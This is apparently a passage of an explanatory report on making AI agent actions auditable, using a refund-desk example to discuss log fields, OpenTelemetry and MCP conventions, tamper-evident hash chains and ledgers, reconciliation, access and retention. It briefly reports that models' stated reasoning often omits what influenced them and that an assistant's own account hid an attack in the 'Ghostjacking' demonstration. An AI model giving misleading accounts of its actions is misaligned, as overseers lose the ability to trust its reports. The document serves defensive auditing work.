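In the paper's formal definition, a run is auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that the organisation sets. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how well auditing works but don't determine whether it is possible. Nian and colleagues give no empirical guidance on the thresholds. Two companies could therefore apply the same definition to the same log and disagree about whether the run is auditable, so the individual measurements are more informative than the overall label.

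The paper also proposes an *Auditability Card*, on which developers answer one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A company choosing between agent products could ask each vendor for one. Aegis, the gateway described in the previous section, has no built-in way to recover from missing logs, according to its sample card.

### Why logging more events may not help

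The undecidable approval rule illustrates a general proposition in the paper. Take a rule π, and let F be the set of fields needed to decide it. Let S be all the steps whose entries could help, which for the approval rule includes both payments and approvals. If some field in F is missing from the entries for every step in S, then

π(L) = ⊥

where L is the log and ⊥ means "undecidable".

An auditor can check the rule only if every field in F appears somewhere in the relevant entries, because combining entries can't supply a field that none of them contains. For example, if a payment log has no approver field, even a million entries won't show who approved the payments.

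At the refund desk, recording the tenth payment would raise coverage from 0.9 to 1.0 but leave decidability at 0.75. Adding the approver to the nine existing entries would help the auditor more than any number of additional events, because it would raise fidelity from 0.75 to 0.875 and decidability to 1.0.

The approver's name doesn't have to be in the payment's own entry. If the control service records each approval with the refund number, the auditor can match the two. If it records only "E-112 approved a refund", she can't tell which refund that was. The log still contains the field, so the proposition doesn't apply, but the rule is undecidable. The proposition identifies only records that are certain to fail, and other records may fail too.

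It also assumes that the rule needs the field in the case being checked. A 40-euro refund complies with the approval rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the missing field only prevents a decision on refunds above 200 euros. If most of the desk's refunds are small, this gap might affect a few payments a week, but they would be the largest ones.

Nian and colleagues call the proposition "not a deep result", but it lets a company check for missing fields before anything goes wrong. For each rule, the administrators list the fields it needs and confirm that some entry contains each of them. They can also test the log by making two refunds of 350 euros in a test system, one with approval and one without. If the entries differ only in their times and reference numbers, nobody will be able to apply the rule to real refunds. The administrators need to repeat these checks whenever the company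 adds or changes a rule.

All of this applies to structural rules, which a machine can check. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgment, because two careful readers with every field of the record could still disagree about whether a particular sentence breaks it. The paper leaves such rules as an open problem.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions include

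A company doesn't have to invent its whole record format. OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard that Google Cloud's topology graphs rely on, has conventions for naming the facts in an agent's trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the tools they use. In their spring 2026 version, the conventions provide about half of the refund record:

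| Part of the refund record | In the conventions | What the refund desk must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | Agent's identifier, name and version; model requested and model that answered | Change the agent's version with its instructions |
| Tool | Name, type and identifier of the call | Nothing more |
| Arguments and result | Optional | Switch them on for payments |
| Parent step | The call's position in the trace | Keep the whole trace |
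| Errors | Type of error | Record refusals and their reasons |
| Authority, rule, decision and approver | No fields for tool calls | Add its own fields |

A company could easily overlook the optional fields and lose details it needs. The amount of a refund is an argument, and the transfer number is part of the result. With the default settings, the desk's trace would show that the payments agent called the payment tool at 10:31 but omit the 350 euros. Action coverage would be perfect, but fidelity would be too low to answer the bookkeeper's first question. OpenTelemetry's default is reasonable because arguments and results may contain sensitive information. For prompts and answers, OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the content elsewhere and put a reference in the trace, which allows separate access controls. The refund record stores the agent's stated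 reason this way.

The agent's identity and the tool call are in different spans of the trace, so a developer who keeps only the tool spans to save space will lose the agent's version and may lose its name.

The format is also still changing. According to Greptime, the conventions were in development in May 2026, with no public date for a stable version. OpenTelemetry's short notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for later versions. One update had already renamed the field for the model's provider, and another had changed how tool calls are named in a trace. Such changes are a small inconvenience for debugging, where developers rarely look back more than a few weeks. But in an audit trail that covers years, an investigator who searches for the new field name will miss the older entries and may conclude that nothing happened. The refund record therefore begins with the version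 of its own format.

### What the Model Context Protocol includes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) determines what information accompanies an agent's call to a tool. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists several changes in the latest release, dated 28 July 2026, that affect audit records.

The Model Context Protocol's release candidate fixes the names of the keys that carry trace identifiers with each call. According to its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a trace can now follow a call from the application through the server to whatever the server contacts next. Several tools already did this, but a company that combined products from different vendors could not count on them to use the same key names.

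The release also removes sessions. In the previous version, every call in a connection could include a session identifier, which investigators could use to group the calls. The OpenTelemetry conventions for MCP that Greptime described in May still had a field for this identifier. Companies now have to group calls by trace identifier or by a number of their own, such as the refund number.

Under the new rules, if a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must send the call again with a new request identifier. If these identifiers were the only way to link requests in the log, a retried refund of 350 euros would look like two unrelated requests. The arguments must include the refund number so that the two can be connected.

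Confirmations work in a similar way. A server that needs more information returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer. In the maintainers' example, the question is "Delete 3 files?" and the answer is yes or no. A "yes" may let the server continue, but it doesn't identify who gave it. The July release also recommends that each call include the client software's name and version. These are self-reported, and they identify the program rather than the employee using it. If the refund desk used MCP's confirmations for approvals, it would still have to record the approver separately.

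MCP has its own logging feature, but the release deprecates it and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records. The old feature will keep working for at least a year. The change in effect leaves the content of these records to OpenTelemetry, whose conventions for tool calls have no field for who approved the call.

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe argues that MCP creates accountability gaps for companies because it lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. For tracing, this is too strong now that the July release has standard trace keys. But the keys only connect records and don't determine what the records contain. A trace of the 350-euro refund could be unbroken from the customer's message to the bank and still omit both the amount and the approver. Duraphe welcomes the release's support for managing agents' access through a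 company's identity provider. That gives an auditor better evidence of whether the payments agent was allowed to use the payment service, but not of whether anyone approved the refund.

### Whether to log the model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can tell an agent to give a reason with each call. This text can give an investigator a lead. If the payments agent wrote "the manager has already agreed to this refund" before it requested the 350 euros, the investigator would look for the source of that claim.

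But the stated reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These are old models, and answering test questions is unlike handling refunds, so the percentages may be quite different for a current agent. The study still shows that an investigator can't rule out an influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

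An agent's account of its actions can be misleading too. In the Ghostjacking demonstration, a log of only the assistant's account would have shown a successful repair instead of an attack.

The refund desk should therefore keep the model's stated reasoning for payments, but mark it as unverified and never use it to decide whether a refund complied with a rule. A statement such as "The manager has agreed" in that reasoning doesn't belong in the approver field. The desk should also store what the model received, including the customer's message and the results of database queries. This is better evidence than the model's explanation because the investigator can check for herself what information the model had.

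A company that finds the reasoning too expensive or too sensitive to record can leave it out and still have an auditable system under Nian and colleagues' definition, which covers policy-relevant actions and doesn't require a model's internal states. The count of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that models process) that OpenTelemetry added for OpenAI's models is no substitute for the reasoning, because it helps explain the bill but not the refund.

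### Why 617 security findings are only indirect evidence

It would be useful to know how many existing agents keep adequate records. Nian and colleagues approach this question indirectly, by looking for security flaws in public code. They use the results of Agent Audit, their own program, which examines an agent's code and configuration without running it. In six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it produced 617 findings:

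| Group of findings | Number | Share of 617 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical severity | 269 | 44% |
| Highest confidence | 134 | 22% |

The groups can overlap. By type, 64 per cent of all findings involved tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

The researchers argue that a system must be secure before it can be audited. In their view, a system can't produce trustworthy records of actions if it doesn't check tool inputs, and it can't attribute those actions if its agents don't authenticate one another. They conclude that "the public default is audit-blind".

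That conclusion goes beyond what the scan found. Agent Audit didn't examine what the six projects record, so it didn't measure coverage, fidelity or any of the other quantities in the paper. A system's security also doesn't determine the quality of its records. A tool that checks its inputs perfectly may keep no log. If the payment tool accepted any amount from the payments agent, that would be a serious flaw, but a gateway could still log every wrong payment accurately.

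Some security flaws do damage audit evidence. An attacker who can run commands on the machine that stores the log may be able to edit it, and one who can impersonate the payments agent will put the wrong name in the agent field. The total of 617 doesn't show how many flaws are of this kind.

Nian and colleagues call their result a lower bound, since the program may have missed flaws. It may also have reported flaws that don't exist. They scanned OpenClaw separately with a later version of Agent Audit and got 680 raw findings. Automatic sorting classified 615 (90.4 per cent) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions. Of the remaining 65, the researchers list 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. The six projects are different software scanned with a different version, so this rate doesn't carry over to them, but it is a good reason not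 to read 617 as a count of confirmed flaws. The researchers describe the scan as proxy evidence.

In their comparison of eleven earlier works on evaluating, monitoring and auditing AI, none covered all five dimensions, and lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. The comparison includes only what researchers have proposed, so a company's own logs may be better or worse.

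A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run each of the six projects through a fixed set of actions, including a refusal, a retry, an approval and a handoff between agents, and check which actions appeared in the logs and with which fields. This would measure coverage and fidelity and, with a few sample rules, also decidability.

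## Protecting the records from alteration and omission

The record of the 350-euro refund names employee E-112 as the approver. If someone can change the approver after the payment, or delete the entry, the bookkeeper may draw a wrong conclusion from records that look complete. The company therefore has to protect its audit trail from changes and have a way to detect actions that were never recorded.

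### Who might falsify the trail

| Who | What they could do | Main defence | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payments agent | Edit or delete entries about itself | The gateway writes the trail, and the agent has no access to the store | Give false reasons for a payment |
| An intruder on the gateway | Change old entries and write false new ones | Keys that change over time, and copies on another machine | Write false new entries |
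| An administrator of the audit store | Edit entries and hide the edit | Write-once storage, and a signing key that she can't use | Destroy the whole store, which people would notice |
| The company | Write a new history with its own keys | An outside party that holds hashes of the trail | Leave actions out from the start |

The company belongs in the table because it may have a motive to tamper with the trail. If a customer sues over a refund, the trail is evidence in the case. The company controls every machine and key that produced the trail, so no internal control can convince the customer that it is genuine.

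### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels:

- *Level 0, none.* Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- *Level 1, append-only.* Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects each entry.
- *Level 2, hash-chained.* A hash links each entry to the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
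- *Level 3, signed.* Digital signatures on entries or batches let an outsider check them without relying on the original system.

Only two of the approaches in their survey of earlier work had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

The company should combine the levels, because a higher one isn't always safer. Write-once storage prevents even an administrator from overwriting or deleting an entry until a set date, provided the administrator can't change that date. A hash chain in an ordinary file doesn't prevent edits, and as the next example shows, the editor may be able to hide them. The company can start by giving the gateway an account that can add entries to the store but not change or delete them.

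### A chain of three refund records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, while a change to one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the previous hash:

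h_i = H(h_{i−1} ∥ e_i)

Here *e_i* is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ∥ means that the software joins the two pieces of data. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. These are three entries for the refund, with invented hashes of four characters (a SHA-256 hash usually appears as 64):

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁, request | Pay 350 euros to account A-77 | h₁ = 7c1e |
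| e₂, approval | E-112 approved 350 euros to account A-77 | h₂ = 9b40 |
| e₃, payment | Payment service accepted transfer T-90871 | h₃ = e2d8 |

Suppose an administrator changes the approver from E-112 to E-140. An auditor who recalculates the approval's hash gets 41fa, which doesn't match the stored 9b40. If the administrator also replaces 9b40 with 41fa, the payment's stored hash no longer matches, because H(41fa ∥ e₃) isn't e2d8. The auditor can see where the first mismatch occurs, but not what the original entry was.

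If someone deletes the payment entry, the request and the approval still form a valid chain, and the refund would look approved but not yet paid to the bookkeeper. An auditor can detect the deletion only if someone has kept e2d8, or at least the number of entries, somewhere else.

The administrator can also replace every hash from the altered approval onwards. Because the function H is public and an unsigned chain involves no secret, the result is a valid chain. One recorder described below takes about 48 microseconds to write and chain an entry. At that rate, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take less than a minute.

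An outside party who received the hash e2d8 at 10:32 could expose all three changes. The altered and rebuilt chains end in a different hash, and the shortened chain doesn't contain e2d8 at all. The outside party doesn't need to see the entries until there is a dispute. Entries added after 10:32 aren't protected this way until the company sends the next hash.

### What a signature adds

Creating a digital signature requires a private key, but anyone with the public key can check it. If the gateway signs each hash with its private key, an administrator who controls the store but not the gateway can no longer rebuild the chain. She can still delete the latest entries, because the signatures on the earlier ones remain valid.

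Nian and colleagues' own example of Level 3 is the Aegis gateway, which signs its records and chains them with SHA-256.

Level 3 does not protect the records from whoever holds the key. If the company holds it, the company can rebuild the chain and sign it again, and a customer who checks the new signatures will find them valid. Publishing the latest hash to an outsider would help guard against this, but the four levels don't include that step.

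Signatures also help with non-repudiation, which means that someone who authorised an action can't credibly deny it later. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends that an approval carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, rather than just the approver's name as text. At the refund desk, E-112 would sign the refund number, the amount and the account together. If she signed only the word "approved", someone could attach her signature to another refund. She also needs sole control of her key, because if the control service keeps it, she can plausibly argue that the service signed without her.

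The payments agent's signature proves only that software with the agent's key made a request, not that anyone had authorised the payment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions, although companies may have systems that nobody has described publicly.

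### Protecting old entries after a key is stolen

An intruder who takes over the gateway can steal its signing key. With one permanent key, the intruder could rewrite the entire history. Bellare and Yee described a defence in 1997 and called the property *forward integrity*. The logging machine changes its key regularly, in such a way that nobody can calculate an old key from a newer one:

k_{i+1} = H(k_i)

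The gateway uses key *k_i* to calculate an authentication code for entry *i*, then calculates the next key and erases the old one. The company's outside accountant keeps the starting key and can derive all the others, so she can check every code.

Suppose the intruder arrives after entry 500 and finds *k*₅₀₁. He can forge entries from 501 onwards. He would need *k*₂ to change the approval in entry 2, but the gateway has erased that key. He could delete entries 401 to 500, but the log would then have to stop at 400 or contain a visible gap, because he can't forge a new entry 401 without *k*₄₀₁.

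*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a low-computation method for untrusted machines that also keeps intruders from reading entries made before the break-in. At the refund desk, this would protect customers' messages as well as the payment history.

Forward integrity depends on truly erasing old keys. If a nightly backup of the gateway contains one, the intruder may find it there. The accountant's starting key is also a weakness, because anyone who has it can forge the whole log. The company must not keep a copy of that key if it wants an outsider to trust the codes.

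### Checking a log whose operator nobody trusts

Forward integrity assumes that the logging machine can be trusted until the break-in. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead treats the log's operator as untrusted from the beginning, which suits a dispute between the company and its customer. Each time the operator adds an entry, it signs and publishes a commitment, which is a hash that depends on every entry so far. Auditors then demand one proof that a particular entry is in the log and another that a newer commitment extends an older one without changing earlier entries.

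With a plain hash chain, such proofs are very long because the auditor has to process every link between an entry and the commitment. Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree instead. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains at the top. Changing any record changes the top hash.

Suppose a tree contains the refund's request, approval and payment, and one entry about another customer. To prove that the approval is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the approval, the hash of the request, and the joint hash of the other two entries. She hashes the approval, combines the result with the request's hash and then with the joint hash, and compares the outcome with the published top hash, all without seeing the other customer's entry.

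The proof grows by one step each time the log doubles. For a log of 80 million events, the tree has about 27 levels. Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with signing moved elsewhere. If the refund desk writes 1,800 entries a day, the prototype would process them in about a second even at the slower rate.

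The operator could also keep two versions of the log. The company might show its regulator a log in which E-112 approved the refund and show the customer one in which she refused it. Each version would pass every check of its internal consistency. Auditors can detect such a fork only if they compare the commitments they received or the company publishes them where everyone sees the same ones.

All these protections fail if nobody checks the records. As Crosby and Wallach point out, an operator who knows that nobody will audit an entry can change it without risk. The refund desk's auditor should therefore choose entries at random, and the company shouldn't know in advance which ones.

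### Two systems for AI records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes an open-source Python library that creates a hash-chained log. The log mainly records a model's history, such as its training data, test results and deployment, and who approved each step. It doesn't record how agents delegate tasks or call tools. The refund desk could use this kind of log to show who released version 2.3 of the payments agent, and the gateway's log to show the payments.

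The library writes one line per event to a file. Each line contains the previous line's hash and its own SHA-256 hash, and the chain starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". A command-line tool adds people's approvals and exceptions to the same log. To check the file, an auditor runs a function that recalculates the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The wider design allows for signatures and publishing hashes to an outside service, but the library demonstrates only the chain.

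The paper claims that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. However, if someone deletes the last entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain and pass the check. The check also can't detect a chain that was rebuilt after entries were altered. The paper shows that such a library is easy to add to existing software, but it reports no tests with tampered logs, so it doesn't show how well the library resists an attacker. It also describes the overhead as modest without reporting any measurements.

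Agent Flight Recorder goes further in design and testing. For each action, it records eight groups of facts, including the action the model proposed, the human approval, the effects, and the delegating agent. Before hashing a record, it converts the record to a format that fixes the order of fields and how numbers are written. Otherwise, two programs could store the same refund as different bytes and get different hashes, and an auditor would wrongly suspect tampering.

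The recorder chains the events and groups them into batches, called epochs. For each epoch *t* it builds a Merkle tree with top hash *M_t* and links it to the previous epoch:

R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1})

It then publishes the 32-byte *R_t* on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The events themselves never go on the ledger.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the system, each with one more layer than the last. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two:

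| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured record | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With public ledger | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain detected changes at nine of ten positions, or 90 per cent. It missed only changes to the last event, because no later event could expose them. But an attacker who deleted the record of each bad payment immediately would always be deleting the last event, so the chain would miss every deletion.

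The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the simulated attackers can't have rebuilt the later links. A rebuilt chain would have passed the check at every position. An attacker who controls the machine could rebuild the Merkle trees as well, unless someone else holds copies of their hashes. The paper states that its detection rates depend on which evidence survives, and that detecting whether someone removed the end of a log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

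The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. Its paper describes the totals as the added amounts. At the end of each epoch, preparing the ledger transaction takes up to about 30 milliseconds, which a real system could do in the background. In a replay of 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, the system added only 14 microseconds. Like the delay from Aegis, these delays are too small to slow an agent noticeably.

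The researchers also compared searches of the structured records with text searches of the plain log. When they looked for one policy check, the text search returned 79 matches, including the correct one, while the structured search returned only the correct one. They had planted the failures and written the queries themselves, and they acknowledge that a plain log is a weak baseline. A company that already has a good log search tool would probably gain less from structured records.

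### A public ledger or an ordinary witness

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing fee for 100 ledger transactions on a test network and converted it to dollars. At 100 events per epoch, publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions there. These estimates assume fixed fees and an Ethereum price of $2,500, but fees and the price both fluctuate.

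The refund desk logs so few entries that it should publish hashes on a fixed schedule. If it waited for 100 entries, a slow evening could leave hours of payments unprotected. Publishing one hash every ten minutes makes 144 a day, which on the same assumptions would cost about 33 cents on the cheaper network and $991 on the main one. The cheaper network often depends on a single operator to put transactions in order. If that operator is unavailable, earlier hashes stay valid, but new ones can't be published until service resumes.

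The company could also send its hashes to an ordinary witness, such as a timestamping authority, which signs each hash together with the time it arrived. Another option is a transparency log, a public Merkle tree that a known organisation maintains. Or the company's outside accountant could store the hashes and return a signed receipt.

| Where the hash goes | What an auditor has to rely on | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
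|---|---|---|
| Outside accountant | The accountant's honesty and storage | The accountant |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's signing key | The authority |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | The log |
| Public ledger | The network's continued operation | Which ledger account and contract belong to the company |

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the public ledger lets disputing parties do without a witness chosen in advance. They didn't build a version with signed summaries or timestamps, so their test can't confirm that the ledger is better than the alternatives. The parties also still have to agree on which account and contract the company uses, and the company must announce these in advance. Otherwise the company could publish two histories under two accounts and later reveal the more convenient one.

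A ledger also doesn't store the log entries themselves. If the company loses or withholds the record of the 350-euro refund, the hash proves only that some log existed. A company that delays publishing a hash gains time to rewrite recent entries, and the ledger sends no alert when a hash is late, so someone has to watch for delays. An accountant who expects a hash every ten minutes can call the company when one doesn't arrive.

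An ordinary witness is a better choice for the refund desk than a public ledger, because the company, its accountant and its regulator can agree on one before any dispute. Two unrelated witnesses would make collusion harder and protect against the loss of one set of hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for partners who have agreed on an auditor. A public ledger makes more sense when agents from many companies deal with one another and the companies share no witness.

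### False entries and missing ones

Cryptography can show that an entry hasn't changed since the company published its hash, but not that the entry was true. In the cyber agencies' scenario of the hijacked procurement workflow, the attacker's approvals would pass every check. Similarly, if the gateway's clock is an hour slow, the trail will preserve the wrong time.

It also can't show that the gateway recorded every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness. Their recorder can detect a missing epoch, but not an event that someone kept out of the log before the epoch closed. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software version it is running. An auditor could then check that nobody had replaced the recording code, although a payment that bypassed the gateway would still be missing from the log.

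Several ordinary checks can find missing entries. The gateway can give each payment request a sequence number before doing anything else with it. If the trail jumps from 117 to 119, request 118 is missing. Entries missing from the end of the trail leave no gap in the numbers, so the gateway should also write a closing entry every hour with the last number it used, even if there were no requests. It should send each request's number to the payment service with the payment. If the service has a transfer numbered 118, the company can't dismiss the gap as a numbering fault.

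The start and end markers that Nian and colleagues suggest do the same for longer steps such as approvals. An "approval started" entry with no matching "approval ended" means the step is unfinished or part of the record is missing. If both markers are absent, the gateway's own start and stop entries can help the auditor tell whether the recorder was off.

The most useful check for payments is reconciliation, in which the auditor compares the trail with the payment service's log, which the desk's staff can't edit. She matches individual transfers by refund number:

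| Refund | In the trail | At the payment service | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-2210 | 350 euros | 350 euros | The records agree |
| RF-2211 | 40 euros | Nothing | The transfer failed or is late, or the entry is false |
| No number | Nothing | 175 euros | Someone bypassed the gateway or deleted an entry |
| RF-2213 | 60 euros | 60 euros, twice | A retry paid the customer again |

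Comparing only the daily totals would be quicker but less reliable, because a false entry for 40 euros and an unrecorded transfer of 40 euros would cancel each other out. The auditor should also wait until late transfers have arrived, or she will report many differences that disappear the next day.

She can check the customer database's log against the trail in the same way. The log should contain a query for every order lookup in the trail, and a query that appears only in the log suggests that someone used the records agent's credentials outside the recorded route. An order marked as refunded with no payment in either the trail or the payment service also needs an explanation.

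For actions without a second record, the company has to rely on known test actions, and it needs many of them. If the recorder randomly loses 1 per cent of entries, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 test actions would all appear in the trail and the company would wrongly conclude that nothing was missing. With 300 test actions, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. These tests can find faults, but they would miss fraud by an insider who hides only his own payments, because every test action would still appear in the trail.

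## Who may read the records and how long they are kept

Sensitive data is hard to remove from an audit trail that nobody can secretly alter. If a customer's bank details get into an entry, write-once storage keeps them until the retention period ends, and every backup is another place they could be stolen from. The company therefore has to decide who may read each part of its records and when each part must be deleted.

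### What an intruder could learn

The refund desk's records combine orders from the customer database and transfers from the payment service with customers' complaints, employees' decisions and the agents' instructions. They may include personal information that nobody asked for, such as a customer mentioning her back operation when she explains why she is returning a chair. The arguments of a tool call may include a password or an access key. The refund rules are also valuable, because someone who knows that no employee reviews refunds of up to 200 euros can keep false claims within that limit.

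According to Google's guidance, logs become attack surfaces because they may contain sensitive tool parameters and users' inputs, so they need their own protection. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite this guidance in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety.

The map of agents contains less personal data, but it would help someone plan a break-in. It shows which agent at the refund desk can send money, and that the records agent can leave files where the payments agent will read them. The "not recorded" labels also show an intruder where nobody is watching. Administrators still need those labels, so the company has to restrict who sees the map.

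### Access by role

| Reader | Task | May see | May not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Keep the agents running | The map, the agents' condition, errors and delays | Customers' messages and account details |
| Security analyst | Investigate suspected attacks | The map with permissions, traffic, and the text of suspicious messages | Customers' identities, unless a case requires them |
| Auditor | Check whether actions followed the rules | Audit entries, approvals, rules and access entries for the period under audit | Passwords, keys and cases outside the audit |
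| Customer | Understand and contest a decision | Her own request, the result, the rule applied and whether a person decided | Other customers' cases, fraud checks and employees' names |
| Regulator | Check compliance with the law | Records that its legal powers cover | Unrelated records |

The refund desk's customer needs access to enough of the record to object to an agent's decision. She is easy to forget because she has no account on any internal system. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenAI's proposal for an action ledger, in which users can check what an agent did for them without approving every step beforehand. Surapani and colleagues similarly want people to be able to see what an agent did with the authority they gave it. The customer gave nobody authority to pay, but she loses money if an agent wrongly refuses her refund.

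The regulator doesn't need an account either. The company can export the relevant entries with proofs that they belong to the Merkle tree whose top hash it published. These proofs don't reveal other customers' entries.

Some roles must not overlap. An auditor who also approves refunds could be checking her own decisions. Other limits need an exception for emergencies. If an analyst needs a customer's identity at night, she can state a reason and get a second employee's approval for access that ends after an hour. Granting this access changes her permissions, so it belongs in the control service, not in the read-only console.

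### How a read-only viewer can leave a record

Suppose the bookkeeper, acting as auditor, opens the record of refund RF-2210. The company has to record that she did so, but she is supposed to change nothing. An access service between her console and the records makes both possible:

1. It checks whether her role permits the fields she requested.
2. It writes an entry in a separate access store with her name and role, the time, the refund number, the fields and her stated reason.
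3. It waits for the store to confirm the entry.
4. It shows her the record.

Her request doesn't change the refund's record, the agents or the payment service. It creates an access entry that she can't prevent, edit or delete, because only the access service can write to the store that holds it. If her role doesn't allow her to read the fields, the service records the refusal.

If the access store stops working, the service should withhold customers' data. It can still show the map without personal data, since operators may need the map most during such a failure. It can save the entries on its own disk and forward them later.

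Reading the access log also adds an entry to it, but each reading adds only one, so the log stops growing when people stop reading it. Automatic refreshes are a bigger practical problem. If ten employees each keep a page open for eight hours and it refreshes every five seconds, their pages make 57,600 requests a day, 32 times the number of entries in the audit trail. Instead of logging every request, the service can record when someone opens or closes the page or changes its filter, and make a separate entry for each customer record they open.

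Access to the access log should be restricted too, because an employee under investigation could learn from it that an auditor had opened all her approvals. The log should contain reference numbers instead of copies of what people read, or it would become a second collection of customers' data.

Someone other than the usual readers has to review the log of who read the records. If an analyst with 12 assigned cases opened 400 customer records, the reviewer should ask why. The log doesn't record anyone who reads a backup or logs in to the database directly, so the company has to encrypt its backups and block direct logins. The log also can't show what someone did with an exported file.

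### Collecting less and hiding the rest

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a common format for agents' logs must have privacy protections from the start, covering what software records, who can access the records and how long companies keep them. Leaving a field out is much easier than removing it later from years of entries.

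Minimisation means leaving out unnecessary data. The refund desk can record only what helps to answer the auditor's questions. She needs to know which credential the gateway used, so the entry contains the credential's identifier but never the secret. Likewise, the refund record uses reference numbers for the customer and the account.

Redaction removes sensitive text from data that the company collects. Software can recognise a card number by its format, but it may miss a sentence about a back operation. A broad rule that removes every long number would also remove order numbers. Redaction has to happen before the gateway hashes the entry, because removing text afterwards looks the same as tampering. Nobody can recover redacted text, so redaction suits passwords and full card numbers but not the account that received a refund, which an investigator may need.

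The company can encrypt only the account field. The operator then sees the time, the agent and the result of the payment, while the auditor also has the key to the account field. Encrypting the whole entry under one key would force the company to show a reader everything or nothing. But nobody can search an encrypted field in the normal way, so the refund number, the time and the amount have to stay readable.

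Each part then needs its own retention period. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no general number of months. It requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it in identifiable form for no longer than necessary. A possible schedule for the refund desk is:

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with the model's full input and output | 30 days | Developers rarely debug older runs |
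| Customers' messages, refunds up to 200 euros | 6 months after the case closes | Most complaints arrive sooner |
| Customers' messages, larger refunds | Until the deadline for legal claims | The message may explain why the company paid |
| Payments and approvals | As long as accounting rules and claims require | Proof of payment and authority |
| Access entries | At least as long as the records they concern | Misuse may come to light late |

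If a customer sues, the company has to suspend deletion of the records related to her case and document that it did so. Otherwise scheduled deletion could destroy evidence the court needs.

### Deleting data without breaking the chain

Deleting a customer's message from an old entry would break the hash chain at that point. The company can avoid this by keeping the message *m* outside the chain and putting only a hash of it in the entry:

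c = H(r ∥ m)

Here *r* is a long random number that the company stores with the message *m*. As long as both exist, an auditor can recalculate *c* and confirm that nobody has changed the message. When the retention period ends, the company deletes *m* and *r*. The entry still contains *c*, so every link in the chain remains valid.

The random number is necessary because people can guess short data. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try all ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers in ten seconds. Guessing is hopeless if *r* is 128 random bits and the company has deleted it.

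Sometimes a company has to keep the message in write-once storage, perhaps because it doesn't trust its own administrators with the only copy. The gateway can then encrypt each message with a separate key, put the encrypted text in the entry and keep the key elsewhere. The company deletes a message by destroying its key.

| What the chain contains | How the company deletes the message | What could go wrong |
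|---|---|---|
| The message itself | It can't without breaking the chain | The data stays as long as the chain |
| A hash with a random number | Delete the message and the random number | Someone keeps another copy of both |
| The encrypted message | Destroy every copy of the key | A copy of the key survives, or someone breaks the encryption later |

Both methods fail if a nightly backup preserves what the company thought it had deleted. The hash is safer when the company can reliably delete the original, because no encrypted copy remains for anyone to attack.

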